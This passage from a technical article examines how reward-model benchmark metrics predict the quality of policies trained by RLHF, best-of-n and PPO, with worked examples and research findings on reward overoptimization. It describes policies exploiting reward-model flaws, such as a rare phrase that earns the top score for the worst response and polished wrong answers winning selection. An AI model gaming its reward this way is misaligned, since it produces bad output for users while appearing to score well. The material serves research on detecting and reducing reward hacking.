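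Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. They came from a different model lineage than the policy they trained, as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a Tulu policy. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts didn't match those used in PPO. Changing the penalty for moving away from the initial policy didn't remove the problem, and other benchmarks didn't predict it either. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

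They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, over several training settings. This shows what a careful developer could get from each reward model, but it hides any later decline from overoptimization. Some reward models with equally good results here might differ in how safely a developer can keep training on them.

Training settings can also change how well accuracy predicts the outcome. When Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.48 to 0.67, then fell slightly with a larger penalty. But with the same reward models and no penalty, their main experiment gave 0.61, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

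*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmarks include many comparisons per prompt, with responses from a variety of models. It also recommends that the chosen and rejected responses differ as little as possible apart from correctness, presumably so that a reward model can't succeed by noticing length or style. The paper warns against designing a benchmark purely to predict overoptimization, because designs that correlated extremely highly with overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of policy performance.

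Ma and colleagues apply the same kind of check to their benchmark for personalized responses. They use each reward model in best-of-n and PPO with a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters, so that any improvement comes mainly from the reward model. They compare the benchmark's ranking of reward models with the ranking of the resulting policies using NDCG, rank-biased overlap and weighted tau, which they chose because a developer mostly wants to identify the best reward models. Their comparison doesn't show whether these measures are good for comparing rankings of responses to one prompt.

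### Errors among the highest-scored responses

Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a reward model's errors near the top of its ranking should matter more as training continues. Wen and colleagues tested this by building test pairs from different parts of the true ranking. Pairs of a high-ranking and a middle-ranking response best predicted PPO results, while pairs of a middle-ranking and a lower-ranking response were the most predictive for best-of-n. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO pushing the policy further towards high scores.

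*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to focus on the top-scoring responses. Suppose the true scores of the initial policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model shuffles the scores among the responses without changing their distribution. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(score / λ), where λ again sets the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so errors near the top have exponentially more influence.

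We can apply their formula to two reward models that each rank 60% of responses correctly. One reverses the order of the best 40%, and the other reverses the order of the worst 40%. With λ = 0.05, the policy moves about as far from the initial policy as it would under best-of-19 selection. "Win rate" is the chance that the policy's response beats one from the initial policy.

| | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Weighted reversed-pair penalty | Win rate |
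|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 100% | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Worst 40% reversed | 84% | 0.68 | 0.064 | 95% |
| Best 40% reversed | 84% | 0.68 | 0.064 | 65% |

Reversing the order of the worst 40% of responses does almost no harm because the trained policy rarely produces them. Reversing the best 40% removes two-thirds of the improvement over an even chance. Accuracy, tau and the gap-weighted penalty are the same for both reward models, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. Top-k overlap can, because the 10% of responses ranked highest by the reward model with the best 40% reversed include none of the true best 10%.

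The theory assumes that responses with equal true quality get equal scores. Real reward models also make random errors, which can give a bad response a very high score.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with scores from rubrics. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by looking for differences between two responses from either a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On health prompts, the trained policy beat a fixed comparison model 21.7% of the time with the original rubrics, 22.4% after refinement with a good pair and 26.5% after refinement with a better pair. Using four better and more varied pairs raised the win rate to 34.4%.

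GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so some of the gain could reflect its preferences. However, the policy's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The experiment supports training reward models to distinguish very good responses, but it didn't compare measures of agreement.

### When more samples make best-of-n worse

Errors at the top of the ranking can also make best-of-n selection worse as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks where every answer is either correct or wrong. Suppose the reward model's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse, because with enough samples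 the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer.

The turning point is roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Two reward models both score correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with σ_c = 1. The first has σ_w = 1.25, scores the correct answer higher in 73% of correct–wrong pairs, and has an n* of about 3,000. The second has σ_w = 1.5 and scores the correct answer higher in 71% of pairs, but its n* is only about 7. The formula gives turning points that are too early. For the second model, the expected top scores of correct and wrong answers meet at about 27 answers of each kind. The turning points are still very far apart for models that differ by only two percentage points in accuracy.

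*Whether or Where?* (2026) looks for this effect in 13 of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, with up to 32 responses per prompt. On programming tasks, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B had a success rate at n = 32 that was only 1.1 percentage points below its peak with responses from Llama 3 8B, but 17.8 points below with responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The paper's measure of how reliable the highest scores are was positive for Llama and negative for Claude.

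Six combinations of reward model and task had negative values overall, and in all six the sign depended on which language model wrote the responses. A single rating therefore can't describe how well a reward model resists overoptimization. On the programming tasks, the highest-scoring wrong answers tended to look polished, so a simple check for badly formed output would probably not remove them. Capping the highest scores helped in the six negative combinations, by about 9 points on average.

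The opposite problem arises when an LLM judge ties many responses, as Landesberg's did. A high correlation over all prompts is then a poor guide to the judge's choices within a single prompt. In *Whether or Where?*, ties were less of a problem among the top responses. In the median case, 73% of prompts had at least one tied score, but only 7% had a tie that affected which responses made the top four.

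### Mistakes that don't harm training

Some reversed pairs matter little, and a few may even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which responses gain probability during reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the rate at which training favours a response is

(its current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score)

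If a response scores below the policy's initial average, training will generally make it less likely, so its exact score matters little. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect.

An error can help when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. In the five-response example, suppose a policy writes the mediocre response C 80% of the time, E 18% and the best response, A, 2%. Their consensus scores are 3.0, 1.2 and 4.8, so the policy's average score is 2.71. The rate is 0.23 for C and 0.04 for A, so training at first favours C over A. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time.

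Now suppose a reward model mistakenly scores C at 1.0. The average falls to 1.11, and the rates become −0.09 for C and 0.07 for A, so training moves the policy towards A from the start. This error helps training but worsens both measures. On all five responses, the reward model would rank C below D and E, which lowers its tau to 0.6 and gives it a weighted reversed-pair penalty of 0.16.

The same analysis shows that a reward model can make a less obvious harmful error by giving a bad response a middling score. The policy may then spend a long time producing that response, even if another scores higher.

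Shang and colleagues use this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each error should harm training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated more closely with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, though some correlations were still weak. The theory covers a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact training steps, and the new measures require knowing the policy that the reward model will train.

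In some of Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward variance predicted early training gains better than accuracy did. Reward variance also depends on which responses the policy generates.

### Evidence for the gap-weighted penalty

No published experiment appears to isolate the weighted reversed-pair penalty and test how well it predicts the quality of a trained policy. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' comparison, which included two measures that use true scores in other ways. The share of the possible best-of-five gain penalizes a wrong first choice according to how much quality is lost, and Pearson's correlation uses the gaps between all the scores. Neither predicted policy quality clearly better than Kendall's tau.

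Shang and colleagues' measures support weighting errors unequally, but they weight an error by its effect on a particular policy rather than by its true score gap. In the last example, the error on C involves gaps of 1.6 and 1.8 points but still speeds up training.

The experiments with Wang and colleagues' scaled loss and Yu and colleagues' composite reward were about training a reward model, not evaluating one. Neither compared policies trained with reward models that had different gap-weighted penalties.

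A direct test could compare the penalty with ordinary accuracy on the same reward models, responses and policies. It would need reward models with similar accuracy but different kinds of errors, like models P and Q in the five-response example. Otherwise the two measures would rank the reward models almost identically, as most of the measures probably did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Why a fixed test can't guarantee a good policy

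All the agreement measures evaluate a reward model on a particular set of responses. Training then changes which responses the policy writes, so a fault that was too rare to affect the measured agreement can become common.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes a reward model give it the highest score, although its true quality is the lowest. A test with 1,000 prompts and five responses each will contain about five such responses. Each reverses four pairs, so the model misranks about 20 of the 10,000 pairs. If it ranks all the other pairs correctly, its accuracy is about 99.8%.

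Best-of-16 selection would sample the phrase on only 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 selection would sample it on 63% and return a terrible response each time. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. If the phrase adds 1 point to the best normal score and λ is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response with the phrase, relative to the best normal one, by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

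Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently small average error on the test data guarantees a low worst-case regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic distributions of test data allow a reward model to achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem in general. The required accuracy depends on how well the test data cover the responses a trained policy might write, which is hard to know in advance.

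Taking test responses from the policy before training didn't consistently improve predictions in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For best-of-n, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 with responses from the policy and 0.75 with the original RewardBench responses, which came from several models. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61. The policy's usual responses before training may include few examples of what it will write afterwards.

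Developers can reduce the risk by pausing training, collecting new responses from the current policy and having people judge them. They can then measure agreement again and retrain the reward model if agreement has fallen. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of repeated feedback as the standard remedy for overoptimization, but slow and costly. Each new test covers only the responses the policy writes at that stage, so further training can again lead the policy to write responses unlike those tested.
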